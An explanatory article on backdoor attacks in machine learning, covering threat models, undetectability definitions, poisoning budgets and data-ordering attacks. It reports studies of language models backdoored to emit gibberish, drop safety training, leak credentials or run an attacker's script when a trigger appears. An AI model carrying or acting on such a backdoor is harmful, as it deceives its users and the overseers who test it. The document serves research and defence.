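# The backdoor threat model for machine learning: tampering with training data, randomness, code or the finished model

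## Where an adversary can intervene in training, and what counts as a backdoor

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden property that lets whoever knows a secret change the model's output on chosen inputs, while the model behaves normally otherwise. Research on backdoors grew rapidly from 2017, starting with BadNets, an experiment by Gu and colleagues on image classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it as the first attack of its kind. Gu and colleagues pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and relabelled those images with a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. The patch is called the trigger, and it can be a physical object. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which a yellow sticker on a stop sign makes the classifier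 label it a speed limit sign. Defences appeared from 2018 on, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on them.

Doctoring images is only one way to plant a backdoor. Training a model is a long computation. Several different people usually supply the data, random numbers, software and machines, and any of them might be dishonest.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and approves or rejects the loan. It does well on every test the bank runs, but Snoogle keeps a secret that lets it alter any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier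 approves it. Snoogle then sells these alterations to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

### One training run

To see where Snoogle or anyone else could interfere, it helps to follow an honest run from start to finish.

Training requires a dataset, a list of examples that each pair an input x (one past application) with the right answer y, called its label. Suppose the bank provides 100,000 examples. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ. Training is the search for values of θ that make the model's answers match the labels. Snoogle starts from random weights, so the model's first answers are useless.

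The loss Lᵢ(θ) measures how wrong the model's answer on example i is when its weights are θ. It is small if the model gets that application right and large if it gets it badly wrong. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) lists one slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a small step against its slope therefore lowers the loss.

Ideally Snoogle would compute the gradient of the average loss over all 100,000 applications before each nudge. That is far too slow for large models, so nearly everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small group of examples, a batch. With B examples in batch number k, the batch loss and the update are

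L̂ₖ(θ) = (1/B) · Σ Lᵢ(θ), summing over the B examples in the batch

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η · ∇L̂ₖ(θₖ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a single weight that stands at 0.50, with η = 0.1. If the slope for this batch is 2, the new value is 0.50 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.30. Another batch might have had a slope of −1, and then the weight would have gone up to 0.60. So each step depends on which examples happen to be in the batch, and also on the weights that all the earlier batches left behind, which is why the order of the examples can change the finished model.

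Computing gradients from small batches saves a lot of computation. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a page in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a standard image classifier trained on the 1.28 million pictures of ImageNet. Ninety passes over the data in batches of 256 make 450,000 updates. The same number of updates with exact gradients, each computed from all the pictures, would take 5,000 times as much computation.

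One full pass over the dataset is an epoch. At the start of each epoch the data loader, the piece of software that feeds examples to the training code, shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches that do not overlap. In batches of 100, the bank's applications make 1,000 updates per epoch, and every application counts exactly once. The shuffle does real work here. If each batch is equally likely to come up at a given step, the batch gradient is right on average:

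E[∇L̂ₖ(θ)] = ∇L̂(θ)

with L̂ standing for the loss over the whole dataset. A particular batch can still be a long way off. The guarantee concerns the average, and it rests on the draw being random. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, remark that "in practice this randomness is rarely tested or enforced", and they build their attacks on that observation.

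The random numbers used in training come from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), which computes random-looking numbers from a starting value, the seed. The seed fixes the whole sequence. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used training library, states that running the same program with the same seed in the same environment produces the same series of numbers, once every other source of variation has been removed. This guarantee doesn't extend across different releases or platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs. In a typical run, these numbers determine the initial weights and how the training data is shuffled, among other things, so whoever picks the seed or writes the generator can influence all of these.

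After the last epoch, Snoogle saves the final weights and sends them to the bank. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back from training. The weights do not change after that, and the classifier outputs a decision for each application it receives.

### Capabilities and goals

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which specifies what the adversary can do (its capabilities) and what it is trying to achieve (its goal). *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes from a lecture that the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan gave at MIT on 7 April 2026, begins with a simple case. An adversary may replace a fraction ε of the numbers in a dataset and wants to move the average as far as possible from its true value. One can prove how far the average can move, but only because both the capability and the goal are specified.

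For backdoors, Choi and Wu state the capabilities in their Definition 3.1. The adversary may modify one or more of the following:

- the training data;
- the randomness used by the training algorithm;
- the training algorithm itself;
- the finished model, directly.

In the bank's case, an adversary could slip false applications into the 100,000, rig the shuffle or the initial weights, alter the training software, or edit the weights after training. The phrase "one or more" also matters, because a dishonest Snoogle controls the randomness, the software and the finished weights outright, and could tamper with the applications too.

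NIST divides the attacker's capabilities differently, into six: control of the training data, of the model, of the test inputs and of the source code, the ability to query the model, and a limit on whether the attacker can choose labels. It puts the random number generator under source code, along with third-party libraries. This grouping is reasonable for someone protecting a software supply chain, but it obscures an important distinction, because an adversary can tamper with the random numbers without changing the training algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for certain simple networks this is enough to plant a backdoor. Their dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random initial weights.

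Choi and Wu set out three goals for the adversary. Let f be the function that gives the correct answer for every input, M the honest model and M̂ the tampered one.

**Goal A, targeted misclassification.** The adversary picks a set S of inputs and makes the model wrong on all of them:

for all x in S: M̂(x) ≠ f(x)

The notes suggest everyone from a particular zip code. Snoogle might arrange for the classifier to turn down every sound applicant from one district.

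**Goal B, universal adversarial examples.** Every input has a close neighbour on which the model gives the wrong answer:

for all x there is an x′ in Ball_ε(x) with M̂(x′) ≠ f(x)

Ball_ε(x) is the set of inputs within distance ε of x. In any application of the backdoor, such as the profile-cleaning service, some tiny edit to x flips the decision.

**Goal C, semantic collisions.** For every input the adversary can produce another one, possibly very far away, that the model treats as nearly the same:

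‖M̂(x) − M̂(x′)‖ ≤ ε although ‖x − x′‖ ≫ ε

(Choi and Wu print M without the hat here, but they go on to attack the tampered model.) For example, given a prosperous customer's file, the adversary can write a second file with very different entries that gets the same treatment. Read literally, the condition is rather weak for a classifier with only two answers, since any such classifier approves thousands of people who have nothing in common, even without tampering. The goal becomes a real threat when M̂(x) stands for something finer than the verdict, such as the internal features from which the model computes it, or when the adversary has a recipe that yields x′ for any x. The lecture's example meets both conditions.

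Choi and Wu call the second and third goals duals of each other, since one is to find nearby inputs with different outputs and the other is to find distant inputs with similar outputs. One can describe the BadNets patch as Goal A, with S the set of all images that carry the patch, or as a version of Goal B in which the same small edit works on every image.

### Bad models, fooled models and backdoored models

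None of the three formulas mentions a secret. Two neighbouring kinds of attack are easy to confuse with backdoors for exactly that reason.

One is data poisoning that merely makes the model worse. Choi and Wu let the adversary change at most εn of the n training examples, and count the attack a success if

Pr[M̂(x) = f(x)] ≪ Pr[M(x) = f(x)]

for x drawn from the ordinary run of inputs. In other words, accuracy drops. The bank loses money and nobody gains a hold over the classifier. The bank would also probably notice. NIST observes that poisoning of this indiscriminate sort usually shows up in standard performance figures, because it drags them down so far. A backdoor has to leave those figures alone. That is why experimenters report two numbers for it: accuracy on clean inputs, which should stay high, and trigger accuracy, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to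 the attacker's chosen label. (Abad and colleagues, like most of the field, call the latter the attack success rate.)

A practical difference is that a poisoner has nothing more to do once training is over, whereas the owner of a backdoor must act again to use it. Goldblum and colleagues base their main distinction on this, separating attacks that touch only the training data from backdoor attacks, which also need some access to the inputs at the time of use. Snoogle's customers supply that access when they submit their cleaned profiles.

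By this standard, the example in Definition 3.1 is odd. Choi and Wu illustrate the danger of an adversary controlling the randomness by noting that permuting the order of the data fed to SGD "may already suffice to cause significant underperformance". Underperformance is an availability failure. The model is generally worse, but no key exists and no chosen input has a special effect. The example shows that control of the data order is worth worrying about, but showing that it can produce a backdoor needs separate evidence. Shumailov and colleagues tried to produce both underperformance and backdoors, but their vocabulary can mislead, since they class a loss of accuracy as an attack on "integrity" and keep "availability" for attacks that slow training down. NIST puts a general loss of accuracy under availability. "Availability attack" is the better name for attacks that reduce general accuracy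 as well as those that slow training, as long as nobody has planted a backdoor.

The other neighbour is the ordinary adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered slightly so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. These are everywhere, and Choi and Wu give a geometric reason to expect them. Suppose the input is a string of n yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and let E be the set of inputs on which the classifier errs. An inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand bounds the share of inputs that lie within b flips of E:

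share within b flips ≥ 1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ(E)

where μ(E) is the error rate. Put in n = 10,000 and an error rate of 1 percent, and 304 flips are enough to bring 99 percent of all inputs to a mistake. That is about 3 percent of the features. In general the number of flips grows like √n. Real loan applications are not strings of independent coin tosses, and whether the argument carries over to messier distributions is, as Choi and Wu point out, a separate question. Still, it makes the bare statement of Goal B look less sinister, since an honest model may come close to satisfying it by accident.

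A backdoor differs from a model's accidental weak spots mainly in having a key. Anyone with enough skill can search for the accidental ones, but only the person who planted a backdoor is meant to be able to use it. Goldwasser and colleagues list further differences. Even if the bank insisted on a training method guaranteed to leave no adversarial examples, an adversary could return a model that looks exactly like the product of that method but has a weak spot next to every input. Proof that the trainer followed the method would not rule this out if the random numbers had been tampered with. The changes to an input that trigger a backdoor can also be much smaller, growing like n^ε for some small ε, where n is the input length, while those that exploit accidental weak spots grow like √n. This comparison applies to very long inputs, and for short ones constant factors could easily outweigh the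 difference.

### Undetectable to whom

"Undetectable" is a word that attack papers use loosely, often to mean that the defences of the day missed the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted something one could prove, so they began by fixing what a backdoor is. It consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier h̃ and returns, along with it, a backdoor key bk. The second, Activate, takes any input x and the key and returns an input x′ with

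‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where γ is the largest edit allowed and the two possible answers are +1 and −1. Snoogle keeps bk, and profile cleaning consists of running Activate.

Now imagine that the bank hires an examiner, meaning any efficient algorithm D, to look at a classifier and output 1 if it seems suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if every such examiner raises the alarm practically as often for honest models as for backdoored ones:

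|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here h is the honestly trained classifier, n is a security parameter (roughly, the length of the secrets involved), and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. "Efficient" means running in polynomial time. An examiner with unlimited time might well succeed, and the proofs all assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard.

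The definition has two versions, which differ in how much the examiner can see. Under black-box undetectability, the examiner can only submit applications and see the decisions. Under white-box undetectability, the examiner receives everything, including the architecture and all the weights, and still does no better than chance. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version, in which the examiner learns only averages such as the overall error rate. The bank's acceptance test on held-back applications is of this weakest kind. It can catch a bad classifier, but a backdoor that works only on extremely rare inputs barely changes the average.

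A separate property, non-replicability, concerns whether outsiders can use the backdoor themselves. Choi and Wu use a simple definition, which says that it should be hard to find an x′ that works, given the model without the key. But an honest model may already have accidental adversarial examples, in which case no backdoor could meet this requirement. The original definition avoids this problem by comparing two outsiders. One receives only the model, and the other receives the model plus as many cleaned profiles as she requests. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second outsider is no better than the first at producing a new adversarial example, not counting the profiles she received. Snoogle needs this property for commercial reasons, since without it a customer who bought one cleaned profile could start a competing business.

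Each known construction is either white-box undetectable or non-replicable, but not both. A backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues build from digital signatures is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, though an expert who inspects the model may well find it. Their backdoor in random initial weights is white-box undetectable, but Activate adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the vector. They leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can have both properties.

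The attack literature uses "black-box" and "white-box" in different ways. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the terms to the detector, and warn in a footnote that this is not customary. NIST applies them to how much the attacker knows. Shumailov and colleagues use them similarly. Their "blackbox" attacker cannot see the model being trained and has no prior knowledge of the data, while their "whitebox" attacker can compute the model's losses directly. Abad and colleagues apply the terms to the attacker and defender together. A "black-box backdoor" could therefore mean one planted by an attacker who could not see the model, or one that cannot be found by a detector without access to the model's internals. These properties are unrelated, so it is safest to use the terms only for the detector.

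### Who holds each point of access

Definition 3.1 lists four things an adversary changes. In practice, a particular person or company controls each one, and recent papers have become fairly specific about who the attacker might be. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons a dataset and publishes it on a popular repository, and a hired trainer who receives a clean dataset and returns a compromised model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), on AI agents, distinguishes the supplier of poisoned training data from the provider of ready-made weights containing a backdoor, which may survive further training on clean data. For attacks on data order, Shumailov and colleagues name the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the random sampling software, the distributed storage manager, and the part of the pipeline that fetches data ahead of time. In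 a large project, different parties may control each of these.

Two further attacks leave the model's weights unchanged. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), the attacker corrupts only the PRNG that an image generator relies on, so the weights remain bit-for-bit identical to the official release. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a distributor who downloads an open language model, replaces the template that formats a user's message before it reaches the model, and uploads the file again.

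| Who | In the loan example | What this party can change | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | A credit bureau that sells past applications | Training examples, and often their labels | *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*; *Malice in Agentland* |
| Storage or cloud operator | The company whose disks hold the applications during training | The order in which examples arrive, and whether some repeat or go missing | Shumailov and colleagues |
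| Library author | The maintainers of the open-source training software | The random number generator, the shuffle, the training code | NIST; *DiffusionHijack* |
| Trainer | Snoogle | The randomness, the algorithm and the weights, and the data as it goes in | Goldwasser and colleagues; *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* |
| Model host | The site from which the bank downloads the classifier | The finished weights and the files packaged with them | *Malice in Agentland*; *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* |

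A bank that trained the classifier itself instead of using Snoogle would remove one row from the table, or two if it also kept the finished model on its own machines. It would still buy data, rent storage and install other people's software.

The chat-template attack and the corrupted image generator fit Definition 3.1 only loosely. In both cases training is over and the weights are genuine, so the definition applies only if "the model" includes the packaging around the weights and the random numbers that the software draws during use. A bank that compared its copy of the weights with the official release would find no difference.

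## Changing the training data

An adversary who supplies training data doesn't need access to the training computers. Suppose the credit bureau that sells past applications to the bank wants to get bad loans approved. It picks some applications from people who later defaulted, changes the requested amount so that it ends in 13 cents, and changes the label from "reject" to "approve". Genuine applicants ask for whole dollars, so the 13 cents can serve as a trigger. Snoogle trains honestly on the full dataset, and the resulting classifier approves almost anyone who asks for $20,000.13.

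### How a poisoned example works

The simplest classifier shows why. It adds up the evidence in a file to get a score s, and approves the loan if s is positive. Let one of its weights, w, count only when the trigger is present:

s = (score from the rest of the file) + w · t

with t = 1 if the amount ends in 13 cents and t = 0 otherwise. A standard loss for a classifier with two answers is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is +1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject". Its slope with respect to w is

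∂L/∂w = −y · t · σ(−ys), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

For every clean application t is 0, so the slope is 0 and the update doesn't change w. A poisoned application has t = 1 and y = +1, so the update raises w by η · σ(−s). If the rest of the defaulter's file scores −3 and w starts at 0, then s is −3 and σ(−s) is about 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch, the first poisoned file raises w to 0.095, and the next raises it by almost as much. After about 40 poisoned files, w passes 3, which is enough to outweigh the bad record, and the classifier approves the application.

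Those 40 files would have the same effect on w among a thousand clean applications or a million, because the clean ones never change w. The poisoned files also push the ordinary weights toward treating defaulters as good customers. But thousands of clean files from defaulters push those weights the other way, and the poisoned files' push fades as w grows and accounts for the poisoned files' labels by itself.

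Real training is more complicated. In a batch of B examples, each example's push on the weights is B times smaller, and many training methods shrink unused weights. A neural network also has no weight reserved for the trigger, so training has to build a detector from weights that could serve other purposes.

### The budget, and room for a second rule

If x̃ᵢ is example i after any tampering, the limit that Choi and Wu set on the poisoner is

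|{i : x̃ᵢ ≠ xᵢ}| ≤ εn

so with ε = 0.001 the bureau may alter 100 of the bank's 100,000 applications. (Each xᵢ here stands for a whole example, label included.)

A small ε does little harm to ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that, under smooth conditions, the poison moves the best weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a shift of that size raises it only in proportion to ε². The language models they trained did not follow this rule exactly, because the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent varied with model size and training time. They also used more poison than a backdoor needs, and it had no trigger.

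Whether a model can learn the attacker's rule depends on its spare capacity. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define "memorization capacity" as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs on which the model could give any combination of answers while still being right on ordinary data. If this number is zero, the model can't learn a backdoor; otherwise, the attacker can make the learner fit what they call "two classifiers in one".

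The loan classifier has this kind of room, since no genuine application uses the cents. More generally, if real inputs vary in only some of the directions open to a linear classifier, a trigger can point in one of the unused directions. With enough unused directions, a random trigger works with high probability, and the attacker need not know what the data look like. For such models Manoj and Blum prove that it is enough to add

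m ≥ C · (V + log(1/δ)) / r

poisoned examples, where r is the share of triggered inputs the attacker can afford to miss, δ is the chance that the attack fails, V measures how flexible the class of models is, and C is a constant. The number of clean examples does not appear. They drew the conclusion themselves: the poison can be a vanishing share of the data as long as there is enough of it.

The strength of the trigger matters too. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a small model exactly to find the trigger strength α that an attacker needs when poisoning a share π of one class. If the model cannot learn new features, α grows like π^(−1/2), so poisoning a share one hundredth the size requires a trigger ten times stronger. If it can, α grows like π^(−1/4), and the trigger needs to be only about three times stronger. In both cases clean accuracy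 changes only in proportion to π². They present this as a mechanism consistent with experiments on language models, which found that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. It explains that finding only partly, because even in the second case a smaller share requires a stronger trigger.

### From digits to faces

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began with handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09 percent of triggered digits did not receive the false label. Some of the network's first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger, so the network had learned to detect it. Their attack on stop signs succeeded on more than 90 percent of test images, and on a photograph of a real sign near their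 office.

Gu and colleagues, however, assumed the attacker was the trainer, and in some runs they had to adjust the learning rate and batch size to make the attack work, which a data supplier can't do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, limited the attacker to inserting examples, with no knowledge of the model or the other data. They attacked face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. Around 50 poisoned images, or 0.008 percent, made a pattern such as a particular pair of glasses work as a trigger more than 90 percent of the time. Five were enough to make the system misidentify one specific face image and close variants of it.

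### Poison with correct labels

A wrong label can reveal the attack, because anyone who reads the bureau's files will wonder why a defaulter is marked "approve". *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which have this weakness, from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

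The naive version of this attack barely works, as the slope formula shows. A sound application might score +3 without the trigger. Its label is "approve", so the push on w is proportional to σ(−3), about 0.05, or a twentieth of the push from a relabelled defaulter. The application's other features already account for the label, so training adds little weight to the trigger.

Attackers therefore make the rest of the example harder for the model to classify. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes two ways of doing this with images. One uses an image generator to blend a picture from the target class with another picture, enough to blur the features that identify its class but not enough to make a person dispute the label. The other turns the picture into an adversarial example for an existing classifier. In both cases, the attacker then adds the trigger. In *Label-Consistent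 Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the loss on such images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, so the model was relying on the trigger to classify them. The survey also describes a variant that hides the trigger in the poisoned images, so that it first becomes visible when the attacker uses the backdoor.

### 250 documents

Language models learn from text instead of labelled files. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous corpus, much of it taken from the public web. The next token acts as the label, so a document in which strange text follows a trigger is a poisoned example. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of supplying one.

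Researchers used to assume that this attacker controlled a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

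Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of a genuine text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

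The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that number with the size of the training data for the smallest and largest models. It also shows how many poisoned documents would make up 0.001 percent of each model's training data.

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| 250 documents as a share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
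| Documents within a 0.001% budget | 71 | 1,548 |

Poisoning 0.001 percent of the training data gives the attacker fewer than the 100 documents that failed against the small model, but six times as many as were enough against the large one. A developer who treated that percentage as a safe level of contamination would therefore be about right for the small model and badly wrong for the large one. Percentages also make large models look safer than they are, since 0.0035 percent of the larger corpus would be about 5,400 documents and an attacker needs far fewer.

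Smaller experiments by the same group gave similar results. The group resumed training an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model was trained on. Putting many in one batch was somewhat less efficient, perhaps because learning the switch takes a certain number of separate updates.

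They then tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Under a formula they fitted to these runs, a hundredfold increase in data adds about five to the number required, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well. The learning rate mattered far more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number required from 90 to 20, as one would expect if each example then changes the model more.

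### Harder behaviours and later training

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and of limited use to an attacker. Anthropic's own summary limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", in models of up to 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues also did not show that their backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a small simulation of that training, they fine-tuned the Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost vanished. The test rather favoured the defence, since the new examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour.

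Work in 2026 supports measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples, but that number varies widely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a success rate above 90 percent with 23 poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the model tries out answers and a program rewards the correct ones. In that setting, 200 poisoned examples disabled the model's safety training when the trigger appeared, regardless of dataset size.

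A more elaborate behaviour took more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent to send out the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year, a backdoor that a publisher of ready-made weights could plant. They varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23 to 99.7 percent, even though their training losses were almost identical.

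Clean data helped the attacker in one respect. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models that had learned the behaviour also showed it without the trigger, which would give the attack away. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a set of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor by itself succeeded when diluted with clean examples of the same task and format. The paper's explanation is that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. If every training file has 13 cents and the label "approve", the model may learn to approve everything. Adding clean files lets it learn that approval depends on the cents.

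Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far of whether a backdoor survives later clean training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models in three clean stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. This produced agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's script whenever it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic", which on some machines would occur without any action by the attacker. After all three stages, the model with 4 billion weights did so on 92.7 percent of test requests, compared with 51.9 percent for the model with 1.7 billion and 13.1 percent for the one with 0.6 billion. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.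 This measure suits an attacker who needs only one success, but it overstates how often a single attempt works.

The way the poisoned documents were written made a large difference. At the largest size, documents that acted out the attack as a conversation reached only 3.2 percent, while the 92.7 percent came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software change. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training more easily overwrites a habit of responding than something the model has learned as a fact.

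But this attack used 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus, roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the success rate in a single run was 1.4 percent, which is above the zero measured without the trigger but far too low for a dependable backdoor. The figure of 250 documents comes from backdoors that produce gibberish, and it shouldn't be applied to a backdoor in an agent that has to survive a full course of training. Because all three models were trained on the same amount of text, the experiment also doesn't test whether the required number of documents stays constant as the corpus grows.

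Other evidence on later training is mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used comments on public discussion pages to make models favour one named entity over another, without a trigger. In this case, fine-tuning on instructions removed more of the effect from the larger model, leaving about 40 percent in a model with 65 million weights and under 15 percent in one with 1.3 billion. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), poisoning less than 1 percent of the fine-tuning data left a backdoor that almost never fired until clean reinforcement learning strengthened it. Developers therefore can't rely on later training to remove the effects of poisoned data, and a test between stages may miss a backdoor that later training strengthens.

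### What remains in the dataset

All these attacks leave evidence, because the altered examples remain in the dataset after training. Testing a model's ordinary abilities can't replace inspecting the dataset. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 percent for the clean model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that search for suspicious examples and remove them before training. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, finding the poisoned examples is nearly the same problem as learning a classifier that resists the backdoor.

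Poisoned examples are hard to find when so few are needed. If an attacker plants 2,500 gibberish documents and a filter catches 90 percent of them, 250 get through. A filter has little to detect in rules stated in plain prose. Given the results of Clarke and colleagues, an inspector who judges examples one at a time can also approve a set that is dangerous in combination.

Still, an inspector who learns the trigger later, perhaps because somebody has used it, can search the stored dataset for it. Unless the attacker disguised the trigger in the poisoned examples, the search will find them, and good provenance records would then show who supplied them. But if the attacker planted the backdoor using only genuine examples, there is no altered file to find.

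## Why the order of training examples changes the trained model

The company that stores the bank's loan applications could influence the classifier without changing any files, by choosing the order in which the applications reach the training code. Each SGD update starts from the weights left by earlier batches, so an application's effect on the model depends on what came before it, even though every epoch uses the same 100,000 applications once each.

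### The term that depends on order

Suppose training stands at weights θ₁ and is about to use two batches, with losses L̂₁ and L̂₂. The first update is

θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L̂₁(θ₁)

The second update needs the gradient of L̂₂ at the new weights θ₂. Since θ₂ is only a small step away from θ₁, one can estimate that gradient from the gradient at θ₁ and the second derivative ∇²L̂₂. The second derivative, or curvature, measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move:

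∇L̂₂(θ₂) ≈ ∇L̂₂(θ₁) − η∇²L̂₂(θ₁)∇L̂₁(θ₁)

Putting this into the second update gives

θ₃ ≈ θ₁ − η(∇L̂₁ + ∇L̂₂) + η²∇²L̂₂∇L̂₁

where every derivative is the one at θ₁. The term in η is a plain sum, which comes out the same in either order. The term in η² multiplies the gradient of the earlier batch by the curvature of the later one. If the batches trade places, it becomes η²∇²L̂₁∇L̂₂, which is usually a different number.

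The same steps work for an epoch of N batches, and Shumailov and colleagues take the result as the starting point for their attacks:

θ_(N+1) = θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇L̂ⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_(k<j) ∇²L̂ⱼ(θ₁)∇L̂ₖ(θ₁) + O(N³η³)

The double sum runs over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. There are N(N−1)/2 such pairs but only N terms in the first sum, so order matters more when the epoch is long or the learning rate is high.

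The order of training examples matters even for a model with a single weight, θ. Let loss A be ½(θ−1)², which is smallest at θ = 1, and loss B be ½(θ+1)², which is smallest at θ = −1. Their gradients are θ−1 and θ+1. Training starts at θ = 0 with learning rate η = 0.1. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.1. The gradient of B there is 1.1, so the second update moves the weight to 0.1 − 0.11 = −0.01. If B comes first, the weight ends at +0.01.

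The formula gives the same answer. At θ = 0 the two gradients are −1 and +1, so they cancel and the term in η is zero. With A first, the term in η² is 0.01 × 1 × (−1) = −0.01. The weight started at 0, where the average of the two losses is smallest, and each order moves it slightly toward the example that came last.

### A hundred examples

The pull becomes serious when many similar examples arrive in a row. Take 100 examples, half with target y = +1 and half with y = −1, with loss ½(θ−y)² and one example per batch. The best weight is again 0. Each update is

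θ ← (1−η)θ + ηy

so the weight is a running average of the targets that gradually forgets the old ones. With η = 0.1, an example from 50 steps ago keeps only about half a percent of its original influence, because 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

Suppose an adversary sorts the examples so that all the +1 targets come first. The first 50 updates raise the weight to +0.995, and the next 50 lower it to −0.99. Although the data are balanced, the model ends the epoch about where it would be if every target had been −1. Strictly alternating +1 and −1 targets does far less harm. The weight then settles into a small oscillation and is near −0.05 after each pair.

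Random orders fall in between. If each example is drawn independently at random with replacement, the weight fluctuates around 0 with standard deviation √(η²/(1−(1−η)²)), about 0.23. A random shuffle that uses every example exactly once typically keeps the weight slightly closer to 0. The table shows the weight after one epoch, starting from 0, for two learning rates.

| Order | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
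|---|---|---|
| Sorted, +1 targets first | −0.99 | −0.16 |
| Strict alternation, +1 first | −0.05 | −0.003 |
| Random shuffle (standard deviation) | 0.21 | 0.018 |
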